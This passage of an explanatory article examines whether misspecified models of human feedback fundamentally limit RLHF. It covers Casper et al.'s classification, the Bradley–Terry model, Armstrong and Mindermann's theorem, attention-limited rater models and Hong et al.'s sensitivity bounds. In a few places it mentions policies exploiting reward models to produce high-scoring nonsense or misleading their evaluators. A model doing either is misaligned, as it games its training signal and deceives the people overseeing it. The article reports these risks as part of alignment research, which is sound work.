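# Are misspecified models of human feedback a fundamental limit of RLHF? The claim of Casper et al. and the replies

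## What Casper et al. claim, and what they mean by "fundamental"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it mainly to turn large language models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They infer what people want from a sample of their feedback, which requires an assumption, stated or implicit, about how a person's values produce the feedback they give. This assumption is called a human-feedback model. A model is misspecified when its assumptions exclude the process that produced the data, and collecting more data does not correct this.

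Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed more than 250 papers on what can go wrong with RLHF. They sorted the problems into "tractable" ones, which better methods could reasonably address within RLHF, and "fundamental" ones. In section 3.2.1 they call the standard way of fitting human values "a doubly-misspecified problem" and classify both misspecifications as fundamental. The strength of that claim depends on what they mean by "fundamental", which they explained only in an appendix to a later version.

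### The method in three steps

In the first step the AI system in training, called the policy and written π_θ, produces examples x₁ to xₙ, and a person responds to each:

yᵢ = f(H, xᵢ, εᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the feedback, H is the human, who is assumed to have an internal reward function r_H, and εᵢ is random noise. For chatbots, an example is typically a pair of answers, and the feedback is the person's choice between them. In the second step, developers fit a reward model, r̂_φ, which gives each output a score meant to represent how good humans find it. They adjust its parameters φ so that the scores predict the recorded feedback as well as possible. In the third step, they use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce outputs that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Without the penalty, language models often learn to write nonsense that scores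 highly.

The person takes part only in the first step. After that, the reward model replaces the person, so any error in inferring r̂_φ from y passes into the policy.

Most developers make that inference with the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connect it to the idea of latent utility, an unobserved quantity behind each choice. For two outputs x¹ and x²:

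P(person prefers x¹ to x²) = exp r(x¹) / [exp r(x¹) + exp r(x²)]

The log odds of preferring x¹ equal r(x¹) − r(x²). When the difference is 0, the person is equally likely to pick either output. When it is 1, they pick the better output about 73% of the time, and when it is 3, about 95%.

This model assumes quite a lot about people. It assumes that each output has a single score for a given person, regardless of their mood or what else is on the screen. It also assumes that mistakes are random, become rarer as the gap in value between the outputs grows, and never make the person choose the worse output more often than the better one. The model has no term for systematic bias, so if an evaluator regularly prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the confident answer gets a higher fitted reward.

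### Two misspecifications

The first half of the claim is that "an individual human's values are difficult to represent with a reward function." Casper and colleagues give several reasons. Feedback can depend on contextual factors that the training examples leave out. Preferences vary with context and change over time. Researchers also make wrong assumptions about how people decide, and Hong and colleagues found in 2022 that these can damage the inference of a person's reward function. Casper and colleagues cite work on mistaken assumptions about people's use of regret, about the range of reward functions worth considering, and about pedagogic behaviour, where people act to teach the system and not simply to get what they want.

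The last reason concerns the reward hypothesis, which holds that goals can be expressed as the maximisation of a reward. Casper et al. doubt that this is true of human preferences. Elsewhere in the paper they mention preferences that are "inherently distributional", with gender balance as an example. Somebody may want half of a system's stories about surgeons to feature women. A score for a single story can't express that wish, because the wish is about the whole collection. This is a deeper problem than missing context, because a developer can record more context, but a better estimate of a reward function doesn't help a person whose values have no such function behind them.

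The second half of the claim is that RLHF usually assumes a single human, although the feedback comes from many evaluators with different preferences and expertise. Casper and colleagues cite three well-known RLHF projects that reported agreement rates of 63% to 77%, either between annotators or between annotators and researchers. Current techniques treat the disagreement as noise, so where preferences really differ, the model is trained towards the majority's.

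The agreement figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because noise alone could produce the whole reported range. Two evaluators with identical values who each independently pick the better output 75% of the time will agree in about 63% of cases. If each is right 87% of the time, they will agree in about 77%. A study by Bıyık and Sadigh, cited in the same passage, is better evidence because it found distinct clusters in human feedback. There is also a mathematical obstacle, since Zhao and colleagues proved in 2016 that binary preferences do not identify a mixture of reward functions without additional context.

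Like Casper et al., *RLHF Deciphered* (2025), a survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, lists misspecification among RLHF's limitations, along with incorrect generalisation and sparse feedback. The dispute is over whether misspecification is a "fundamental" limitation.

### The same labels, different values

The paper illustrates the problem in its discussion of feedback types (section 3.1.4) with an evaluator who compares options of type A with options of type B. The evaluator always recognises that A is worth 1. In 40% of cases they recognise that B is worth 10, but in the other 60% they overlook its value and conclude that it is worth 0.

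The evaluator therefore chooses A in 60 comparisons out of 100. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these choices will learn the log odds as the reward difference, r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A million further comparisons would only make this estimate more precise, and a policy trained on the reward model will favour A.

B's true value depends on whether the zeros are correct. If they are, B is a gamble that fails six times in ten, and its average value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. If they are oversights, and B is just as good in the cases where the evaluator missed its value, then B is worth 10. The labels are the same either way. Choosing A over B gives up an average of 3 points per choice if the zeros are correct and 9 if they are oversights.

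This example involves two separate faults. The first is that a comparison records which option a person prefers but not by how much. If B's good cases had been worth 2 instead of 10, the evaluator would have made the same choices, yet B's average would have been 0.8, below A's, if its other cases were truly worth 0. Casper et al. use the example to show that comparisons lead to policies with high median performance rather than high average performance. Numerical ratings would fix this fault, at least for an evaluator who can give consistent ones, though Casper et al. warn that people's ratings are often poorly calibrated.

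Ratings do not correct the other fault. An evaluator who overlooks the value of B will rate it 0, and the ratings will average 4 even if B is always worth 10. To arrive at 10, a developer has to know or assume that the zeros are mistakes. The labels do not contain that information, so it has to come from a human-feedback model or from further evidence, such as a slower second look at the cases marked 0.

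### The richer model in Appendix A

Casper and colleagues do not leave the matter at criticism. In Appendix A, which both versions of the paper contain, they replace the one-line account of feedback with a fuller one:

H_sample, H_feedback ~ ΔH

xᵢ ~ s(π_θ, H_sample, c_sample)

yᵢ = f(v(π_θ, xᵢ), H_feedback, c_feedback)

The symbol ~ means "drawn from". Each new term answers a particular defect of the original equation.

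| Term | Meaning | Defect that it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| ΔH | A joint distribution of humans or groups | The assumption of a single human |
| s | The process that selects examples, possibly with a person's help | The assumption that examples always come straight from the policy |
| c_sample, c_feedback | The contexts in which people help select examples and give feedback | The assumption that people behave alike at all times and in all settings |
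| v | A rendering function, which turns the output into what the evaluator sees | The assumption that the evaluator and the reward model have the same information |

The rendering function may show an evaluator less than the whole situation, as with a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene, or more than the model's output, as with tools that expose the model's inner workings.

This formulation clearly describes better where the data come from, but it is not yet a method for learning values. The function f now maps a person, a view and a context directly to a piece of feedback, without the internal reward function r_H. That is consistent with Casper et al.'s doubts about rewards, but it leaves open how a developer should infer what the person values from the feedback y. In the example, the equations allow for both an evaluator who overlooks the worth of B and one who judges B correctly.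 Casper et al. offer the formulation as a guide to future work, to "better account for" things that RLHF training commonly ignores. If such work succeeded, it would repair part of a problem that they class as fundamental.

### How the authors qualify the label

The first version of the paper, from July 2023, has no appendix justifying the classification. In section 6, Casper et al. write that some problems "cannot fully be solved and instead must be avoided or compensated for". The September 2023 revision added Appendix B, which defines "fundamental" and gives a short reason for each label. A problem is fundamental if overcoming it "would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF". Casper et al. call this distinction "soft" and some cases "marginal".

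Calling a problem fundamental in this sense is a claim only about RLHF. Other methods may be able to solve the problem, and changes to RLHF may reduce it a good deal, as long as they don't eliminate it.

One sentence in Appendix B is almost certainly missing a "not". Casper et al. write that improvements to RLHF can alleviate many of the fundamental problems, but the sentence ends "they could be fully addressed with RLHF". It opens with "Although", which requires a contrast, and the next sentence begins "As a result" and recommends avoiding such problems or compensating for them. In section 6 of the same revision, Casper et al. also call for non-RLHF approaches.

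Appendix B of the revision also says that fundamental problems "should" be avoided or compensated for, where the July text had "must". This is little evidence of a retreat, because Section 6 of the revision still has "requires", and Casper (2023), a summary under the same title that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published four days after the revision, kept "must". Every version also allows compensating for the problems instead of avoiding them. Casper et al. advise surrounding RLHF with other safety measures, and they expect RLHF to keep playing a major role.

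Casper et al. soften the label "fundamental" most in their entries for the two halves of the double misspecification. They write that the problem in the individual case "is marginal". They say better modelling can help in practice, but solutions based on RLHF will still be limited by the intractability of modelling context perfectly and by problems with the reward hypothesis. They describe the societal case as a broader limitation of AI alignment itself "instead of being a fundamental limitation with RLHF", which comes close to withdrawing the label. If people hold conflicting values, no other training method will satisfy all of them either. The paper compares this to democracies, which generally fail to align diverse preferences but tend to be more acceptable than less democratic alternatives. The practice of fitting a single reward function to everyone remains specific to RLHF, but the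 paper lists remedies for it, including reward models that represent several groups of evaluators.

### Whether the line is consistent

Casper et al. also apply their definition unevenly, giving opposite labels to two problems on nearly the same premise. They class evaluators' simple mistakes as tractable, while conceding that human mistakes "can never fully be overcome". They class the danger that a policy will mislead its evaluators as fundamental, because human fallibility "cannot fully be overcome". One could defend this, since they add that fallibility matters especially under optimisation pressure from the policy. Careless slips may average out, whereas training can lead a policy to exploit a systematic weakness. But that is a different test from the one in their definition.

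Partial observability raises the same difficulty. Evaluators may not see everything relevant to their judgement, but Casper et al. call this problem tractable because developers can show them all the information in the policy's observations. Casper et al. admit that presenting it comprehensibly may be hard. The missing context of section 3.2.1 is nearly the reverse problem, since the evaluator is influenced by something that the reward model's inputs omit. Developers could record some of that context and add it to the inputs. For missing context, however, Casper et al. ask for perfect modelling and count the shortfall as fundamental, while they accept an imperfect display for evaluators as enough to make partial observability tractable.

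Casper et al. changed their minds about one problem, the tendency of reward models to generalise badly from correctly labelled data. They class it as tractable in the July text but as fundamental, though marginal, in Appendix B. Their reason is that no finite sample perfectly represents an infinite range of cases, but few problems in machine learning would be tractable by that standard.

Whether a problem counts as fundamental therefore depends largely on how complete a solution has to be. If "overcoming" a problem means removing every trace of it, simple mistakes and partial observability are fundamental limits too. If it is enough to reduce the error to a tolerable level, then context, changing preferences and wrong assumptions about decision-making seem like problems that better modelling could solve. The doubt about the reward hypothesis best fits Casper et al.'s definition of "fundamental",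 because a developer who gave up fitting a reward would arguably have given up RLHF.

This reasoning does not depend on the best-known impossibility result in the area, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from their biases. Casper and colleagues cite that work once, as "Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018", the second of two references for the remark that modelling human irrationalities "can make reward learning difficult". The consequence they draw is "a trade-off between efficiency and accuracy". They do not state the theorem, and they do not use it in their reasons for the label in Appendix B. An argument from the theorem to a limit on RLHF needs its own premises.

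## The case that the limit cannot be removed by better modelling

The strongest case for a permanent limit is that no amount of feedback is enough to determine which model of human feedback is right, so replacing the crude Bradley–Terry model with a better one would not remove the limit. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, made an early informal version of this argument in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a developer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The developer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano thought that even this problem was wide open.

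Making the model of the person more accurate doesn't remove the limit, because a perfectly accurate model reproduces the person's mistakes too. An AI system meant to do better than the person must identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. The model of error is therefore "the main affair", as Christiano put it, and ordinary machine learning can't train it, because predictive accuracy doesn't show which decisions were good. He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

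### Every set of values fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann turned this worry into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. The behaviour is a policy π, which specifies an action for every situation. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, so further observation can't help.

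**Theorem.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

**Proof.** Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the consequence is serious. Suppose that someone eats cake whenever there is cake on the table. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for eating | Reward for abstaining |
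|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and likes cake | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent, and eats by rote | Ignores the reward and follows the habit | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-rational, and hates cake | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |

An assistant that accepted the first explanation would serve more cake, and one that accepted the last would hide it. Watching the person for another year wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same behaviour in every situation.

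Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, not knowing whether every reward should be doubled is harmless, because doubling them all leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains, because it comes from not knowing how rational the person is.

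Economists face a related problem: even when they assume a particular form of rationality, people's behaviour does not fully determine their rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this problem to work by Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Rust in 1994. One remedy is to assume the value of one action in each state, which leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as the behaviour can determine. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards are false, but the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the assumption is right.

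Knowing how a person works inside may not be enough to tell what they value either. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes a simple agent whose whole algorithm is to press one button until an outsider operates a switch, and then press another. The algorithm is the same whether the agent values the first button and the switch overrides its wishes, it values the second and the switch frees it to act, or the switch changes what it values.

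### How much a wrong guess could cost

The theorem leaves open whether an AI system could find a cautious policy that does tolerably well under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Regret is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. For any policy π that the AI system follows:

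max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

In words, some reward function gives the chosen policy at least half the worst regret that any policy could have.

The proof by Everitt and colleagues pairs each possible reward function R with its opposite, 1 − R. The agent sees rewards between 0 and 1 that may be corrupted in any way, so if the true reward function could be R, it could also be 1 − R, with a different corruption producing the same observations. A policy that earns 70 points over 100 steps under R would earn 30 under 1 − R. If the best possible total is 100 in both cases, the policy's regret is 30 under R and 70 under 1 − R. The two regrets add up to 100 for any policy, so at least one of them must be 50 or more.

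Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound by treating a person's behaviour as a corrupted signal of what the person values. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since allowing every possible corruption breaks the connection between the observed reward and the true one. The bound also describes the worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones, and doesn't show how likely that case is. Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal" in their introduction, but this bound guarantees only half the maximum.

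### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main new contribution is an argument that this rule doesn't eliminate the theory that the person hates cake and always does the opposite of what they want.

They measure the complexity of an object by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In any compatible pair, applying p to R gives the policy π, so a program that outputs the pair needs only a short addition to output π. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. But each of the three cake explanations needs only π and a few extra lines of code, such as "follow π" or "give reward 1 for doing what π does". These "degenerate" pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity.

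The correct explanation also has a counterpart with the opposite values. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function the way p treats the negative of that function. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R). The two pairs are about equally complex because they differ only by two minus signs.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that degenerate pairs are still simple when the measure includes running time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has at least one trivial part. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that act by rote in some situations and maximise a reward in others.

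### What they proved and what they conjectured

The theorem about compatible pairs needs no assumption about simplicity, but the complexity results depend on a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as negation are short. In a contrived language, the correct pair could have the shortest program. Even in a reasonable language, small differences in program length may matter, because each extra bit halves an explanation's probability under the usual simplicity prior. A gap of ten bits makes an explanation about a thousand times less likely. Simplicity might therefore make one of (p, R) and (−p, −R) more probable than the other, but nothing guarantees that it would favour the true values.

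Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgements about rationality, is more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour wrong answers. They call their arguments for this "mostly qualitative". A reasonable pair has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, it must explain why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and one person's judgement can change after hearing an argument. Finally, nobody has found a simple method for deriving values from behaviour, despite a long search.

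These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be noticeably more complex than the human behaviour it produces, which is also complex. If the brain works by pursuing values with certain biases, a description of those values and biases might be among the shortest descriptions of the behaviour. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity still couldn't identify it.

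One of the paper's NIPS 2018 reviewers pressed Armstrong and Mindermann on this point, calling the formal version of the assumption in the submitted draft strong and unjustified, and adding that the constants in the proof might be large. Their response convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score but still saw little novelty in the regret result beyond Everitt and colleagues' work. Another reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about people without any experimental evidence. That objection has some force against the conjecture but none against the theorem, which holds for any behaviour.

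### From behaviour to ratings

Giving feedback is behaviour, and a rater's policy includes the choice they would make between any two answers, so the theorem applies to those choices as it does to eating cake. Casper and colleagues trace RLHF back to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that one can learn people's goals from what they do. The evaluator who may or may not be overlooking the value of option B is a small example of the difficulty.

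Richer feedback doesn't avoid the problem. If a developer asks raters to explain their choices or point out their own mistakes, their answers are more behaviour, which a planner that acts by rote can also reproduce. Asking raters to reconsider slowly helps only if their slow judgements are closer to their values than their quick ones. That is plausible, but it is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a premise about values or mistakes that can't be inferred from observed behaviour alone. They don't claim that developers can't get such premises elsewhere.

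The theorem does not limit how well a reward model can predict ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer predicts behaviour perfectly from the start, and Casper and colleagues describe the reward model as imitating human evaluations. The theorem is therefore no obstacle for a developer who wants only outputs that people would rate highly. A limit on RLHF follows only with the further claim that the goal is what people value, and that this differs in important ways from what they rate highly. Casper and colleagues make that claim separately, when they warn that reward models learn human approval instead of human benefit.

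In practice, developers get around the theorem by assuming a particular planner in advance. The Bradley–Terry model does this by treating the rater's mistakes as random, an assumption called Boltzmann rationality. Under that assumption, comparisons determine differences in reward. Feedback cannot prove the assumption, although it can sometimes disprove it.

### When raters miss the difference

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for comparisons, with a much more realistic model of the rater than someone who hates cake and eats it anyway. In this model, the log odds of preferring output i to output j are:

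ℓᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

Here Rᵢ − Rⱼ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought. The attention βᵢⱼ, which is never negative, is how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default ηᵢⱼ is the rater's tendency to favour one output for other reasons, such as its position or format. Xing assumes this formula and motivates it with economic theories of how people ration their attention.

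When raters split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way the raters didn't notice. The Bradley–Terry model always assumes they are equally good. This assumption is most dangerous when one answer is fluent but subtly misleading.

Comparisons can sometimes reveal the problem. Under Bradley–Terry, log odds are differences between scores, so they must sum to zero around any cycle: (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0. Xing proves that scores can reproduce the log odds exactly if and only if every cycle sums to zero. This condition holds when evaluators pay equal attention to every pair, but generally fails when their attention is uneven. However, it also holds when evaluators consistently prefer a familiar format, and the fitted reward then includes that preference as if it were value.

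Developers can fit a Bradley–Terry model even when the data fail the test, and the result can be badly wrong. In Xing's example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. With one choice of scale, the numbers are:

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Raters who choose the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
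| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right on every pair. But no set of scores fits the votes exactly, because the cycle would have to sum to 0 and it sums to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. With equal numbers of votes on each pair and C's score set to 0, the best fit gives A about 0.98 and B about 1.11, which wrongly ranks B above A. B's easy win over C raises its score, while A's advantages raise its score less because raters barely notice them. More votes would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

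If a developer can rule out defaults, they can ignore the margins in this example and count which item won each pair. Clear majorities then show which item is better, but not by how much. If defaults are possible, the majorities don't establish even that. For any values v and any attention levels β, setting each default to ηᵢⱼ = ℓᵢⱼ − βᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ) gives exactly the observed log odds, so every set of values fits. The default plays the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's rote planner.

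Low attention greatly increases the number of labels needed, even when the developer knows its level and there are no defaults. Xing proves that the number needed to tell which of two outputs is better grows at least in proportion to 1/(β²δ²), where β is the rater's attention and δ is the difference between the outputs' values. For a difference of 1 and an error rate of at most 5%, the bound is about 3.24 labels (so at least 4) when β is 1, 324 when β is 0.1, and 32,400 when β is 0.01. With no attention, no number of labels is enough. Casper and colleagues class mistakes due to limited attention as tractable, but this result suggests that developers would have to make raters more attentive, not simply buy more labels.

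### Evidence from votes and eye movements

Xing applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which reduced the data from 57,477 comparisons of 64 models to 15,001 comparisons of 32 models, in 74 pairs. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing also simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Cycles accounted for an average of 2.5% of the variation in the simulated sets, and fewer than 1% of the sets reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

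A single score per model therefore cannot explain the votes exactly, but the misfit is tiny, at about 0.0034 bits per comparison before correcting for noise. The result also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Xing points out that the votes pool many people and prompts, which can create cycles even when every voter is paying attention. The result is good evidence that the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly right here, but not that it is far wrong. The test would not detect a shared bias towards a certain style, which could be much larger than this misfit.

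Xing's other study used an existing experiment in which the right answers were known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle, while the experimenters recorded their response times and eye movements. The effect of one step of difference on people's choices varied sixfold, from 0.45 to 2.70 in log odds. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other went with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real difference. This resembles a default, though people may also look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

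People's choices carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. Their response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. On average, people took 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

Xing's proof covers only comparisons, so recording response times could help developers tell a near-tie from a difference that raters missed. But response times are also behaviour, and using them requires an assumption about how they relate to value. Researchers could check that assumption in the bar experiment because they had set the angles themselves, whereas they have no known correct answers to check it against for human values.

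## The case that better models of human feedback are enough

No model of how people give feedback will ever be perfect, but optimists argue that an imperfect one is enough if smaller errors in the model lead to smaller errors in the inferred reward. Every improvement in the model would then bring the AI system closer to what people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied when this is true in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Casper et al. cite their paper for the harm that wrong models do, but its main message is hopeful. Dragan is an author of both papers.

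### How a tiny bias can ruin the inference

Suppose a person's true reward function has parameters θ* and the person follows a policy π*. The developer assumes a different policy π̃ and chooses the parameters θ̃ that make the recorded actions most probable. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between θ̃ and θ*, and the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log of the ratio between the person's real probability of taking an action and the probability under the assumed model. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree.

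Their first theorem is a negative result. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model, any finite set of recorded actions and any ε > 0, there is a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε in every situation, but the reward inferred from their actions is badly wrong. The theorem puts the squared error above half the square of the greatest distance between two candidate parameters. That constant is too high, though the conclusion still holds with a smaller one. An inferred value in the middle of a range is never more than half the range from the truth, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the range squared.

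In their example, actions are numbers from 0 to 1. A person with θ near 0 gets more reward from low actions, and a person with θ near 1 gets more from high ones. Someone with θ near 0 might wildly overvalue a tiny interval of actions next to 1. Because the interval is so narrow, the person hardly ever acts within it, and the bias barely affects the divergence. But if the only recorded action falls there, the developer infers that θ is near 1.

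Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions, which may not be typical of what the person does.

### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Their second theorem concerns the average over the datasets that a person might produce:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × Eₛ[KL(π*(·|s; θ*) ‖ π̃(·|s; θ*))]

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward. The right side contains the divergence between what the person does and what the assumed model predicts for someone with the same true reward, averaged over the situations s that the person encounters. The constant c comes from assuming that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the log probability of any action, plotted against the parameters, bends downwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)θ², so it has at most one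 peak.

With unlimited data, the average log probability of the person's actions under the assumed model is highest at θ̃, and strong log-concavity makes it at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² lower at θ*. But it can't be lower by more than the KL divergence, which is the gap in average log probability between the assumed model at θ* and a perfect model of the person. Combining these two bounds gives the theorem. This version of the argument needs only the assumed model to be log-concave, which helps the optimists because developers can check this for their own model but not for the person.

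Suppose raters compare two answers, and let θ be the difference in reward between them, with a true value of 1. The developer assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that raters will choose the better answer 73% of the time. But the better answer is also longer, and raters' liking for length adds a bias b to the log odds of choosing it. If the log odds stay between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105.

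| Bias b | Raters who choose the better answer | KL divergence | Largest error the theorem allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.0010 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 77% | 0.0037 | 0.26 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.0137 | 0.51 | 0.4 |

Halving the bias roughly halves the largest possible error. But the guarantee weakens quickly when comparisons can be lopsided. If the log odds range from −6 to 6, c falls to about 0.0025, and the largest possible error for a bias of 0.2 rises from 0.26 to 1.73.

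Log-concavity can also fail for ordinary behaviour. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. Someone who moves up could therefore have a reward parameter in either range.

### Tests on simulated biases and on ten people

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three small gridworlds, where an agent could settle for a nearby reward of 1 or cross dangerous ground to reach a goal worth 3. They simulated people who underestimated the 30% chance of slipping, and others who cared too little about the future. In both cases the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position.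 Some simulated players misjudged the engine's power, and others were still learning.

These experiments are more encouraging than the theory alone. Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for people with mistaken beliefs about where their moves lead. The bound is in terms of the size of the mistake, but in their gridworld it is 75,000 times the mistake.

For their last experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten, treated it as the true human behaviour, and then tried assumed models that mixed it with near-perfect play. The larger the share of human behaviour in the mixture, the more accurately they inferred the landing pad's position. Some improvement was inevitable, since the final mixture was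 the human policy itself. The absence of any sudden jump in the error along the way is more informative.

### What the guarantee assumes

Hong and colleagues assume that the data and the true human model together determine a unique reward. They call this assumption "rather strong" and set the question of identifiability aside. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, that nobody knows which human model is true. Calculating the KL divergence in the bound requires the true reward, which the developer doesn't know. In the long-answers example, a Bradley–Terry model with θ̃ = 1.2 predicts the votes perfectly, so the developer can't tell from the votes that the reward is wrong by 0.2.

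The theorem also bounds only the error in the reward, not the harm from acting on it. Hong and colleagues explain that some environments greatly amplify small differences between two reward functions, so performance can't be bounded in general without knowing where the system will operate. They warn that developers who rely on the theorem when log-concavity fails could get catastrophically bad results and not realize it.

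### Which mistakes are worth correcting

If developers can't model everything about people, they need to know which errors do the most damage. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They found that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than keeping one's initial guess about the reward. Modelling the right type of bias often gave much better results, even when its strength was wrong.

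A bias can even make people easier to understand if the developer knows about it. In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, the driver had one of four possible reward functions, so an observer began with two bits of uncertainty. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged almost the same way under all four, so their behaviour revealed less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, which revealed about one bit. In random environments, every bias except one modelled on loss aversion helped at some strength. But the researchers knew the bias because they had programmed it, and they acknowledge that benefiting from irrationality requires a precise model of it.

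Another common mistake is to misjudge which options a person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

Some of these errors cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from the real and assumed sets of options, and if the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. Individual cases can still go badly, and the worst errors in their simulations occurred when the assumed set wrongly included the best option and omitted some that the person had considered. Average regret in those cases was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for the other kinds of error. In one case, a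 person who disliked both lava and long routes chose the better of two bad routes. The algorithm compared that route with shorter, safer ones that the person had not considered, and inferred that they wanted to walk a long way through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This advice matters most for demonstrations, where the alternatives are implicit, and less for ordinary RLHF comparisons, where the developer knows which two answers the rater saw.

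### Repairs for RLHF

Researchers have also tried to replace particular assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. Each repair requires new assumptions of its own.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) drop the assumption that each output has one value for all raters and circumstances. Hidden context is anything that affects the rating but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is. They prove that a standard reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an output wins against the others. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value. Suppose that information about a grant for poor students is worth 20 points to 20% of users and costs the rest 1 point each. An answer that includes it is worth 3.2 points more on average than one that leaves it out, but loses 80 of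 100 comparisons between them.

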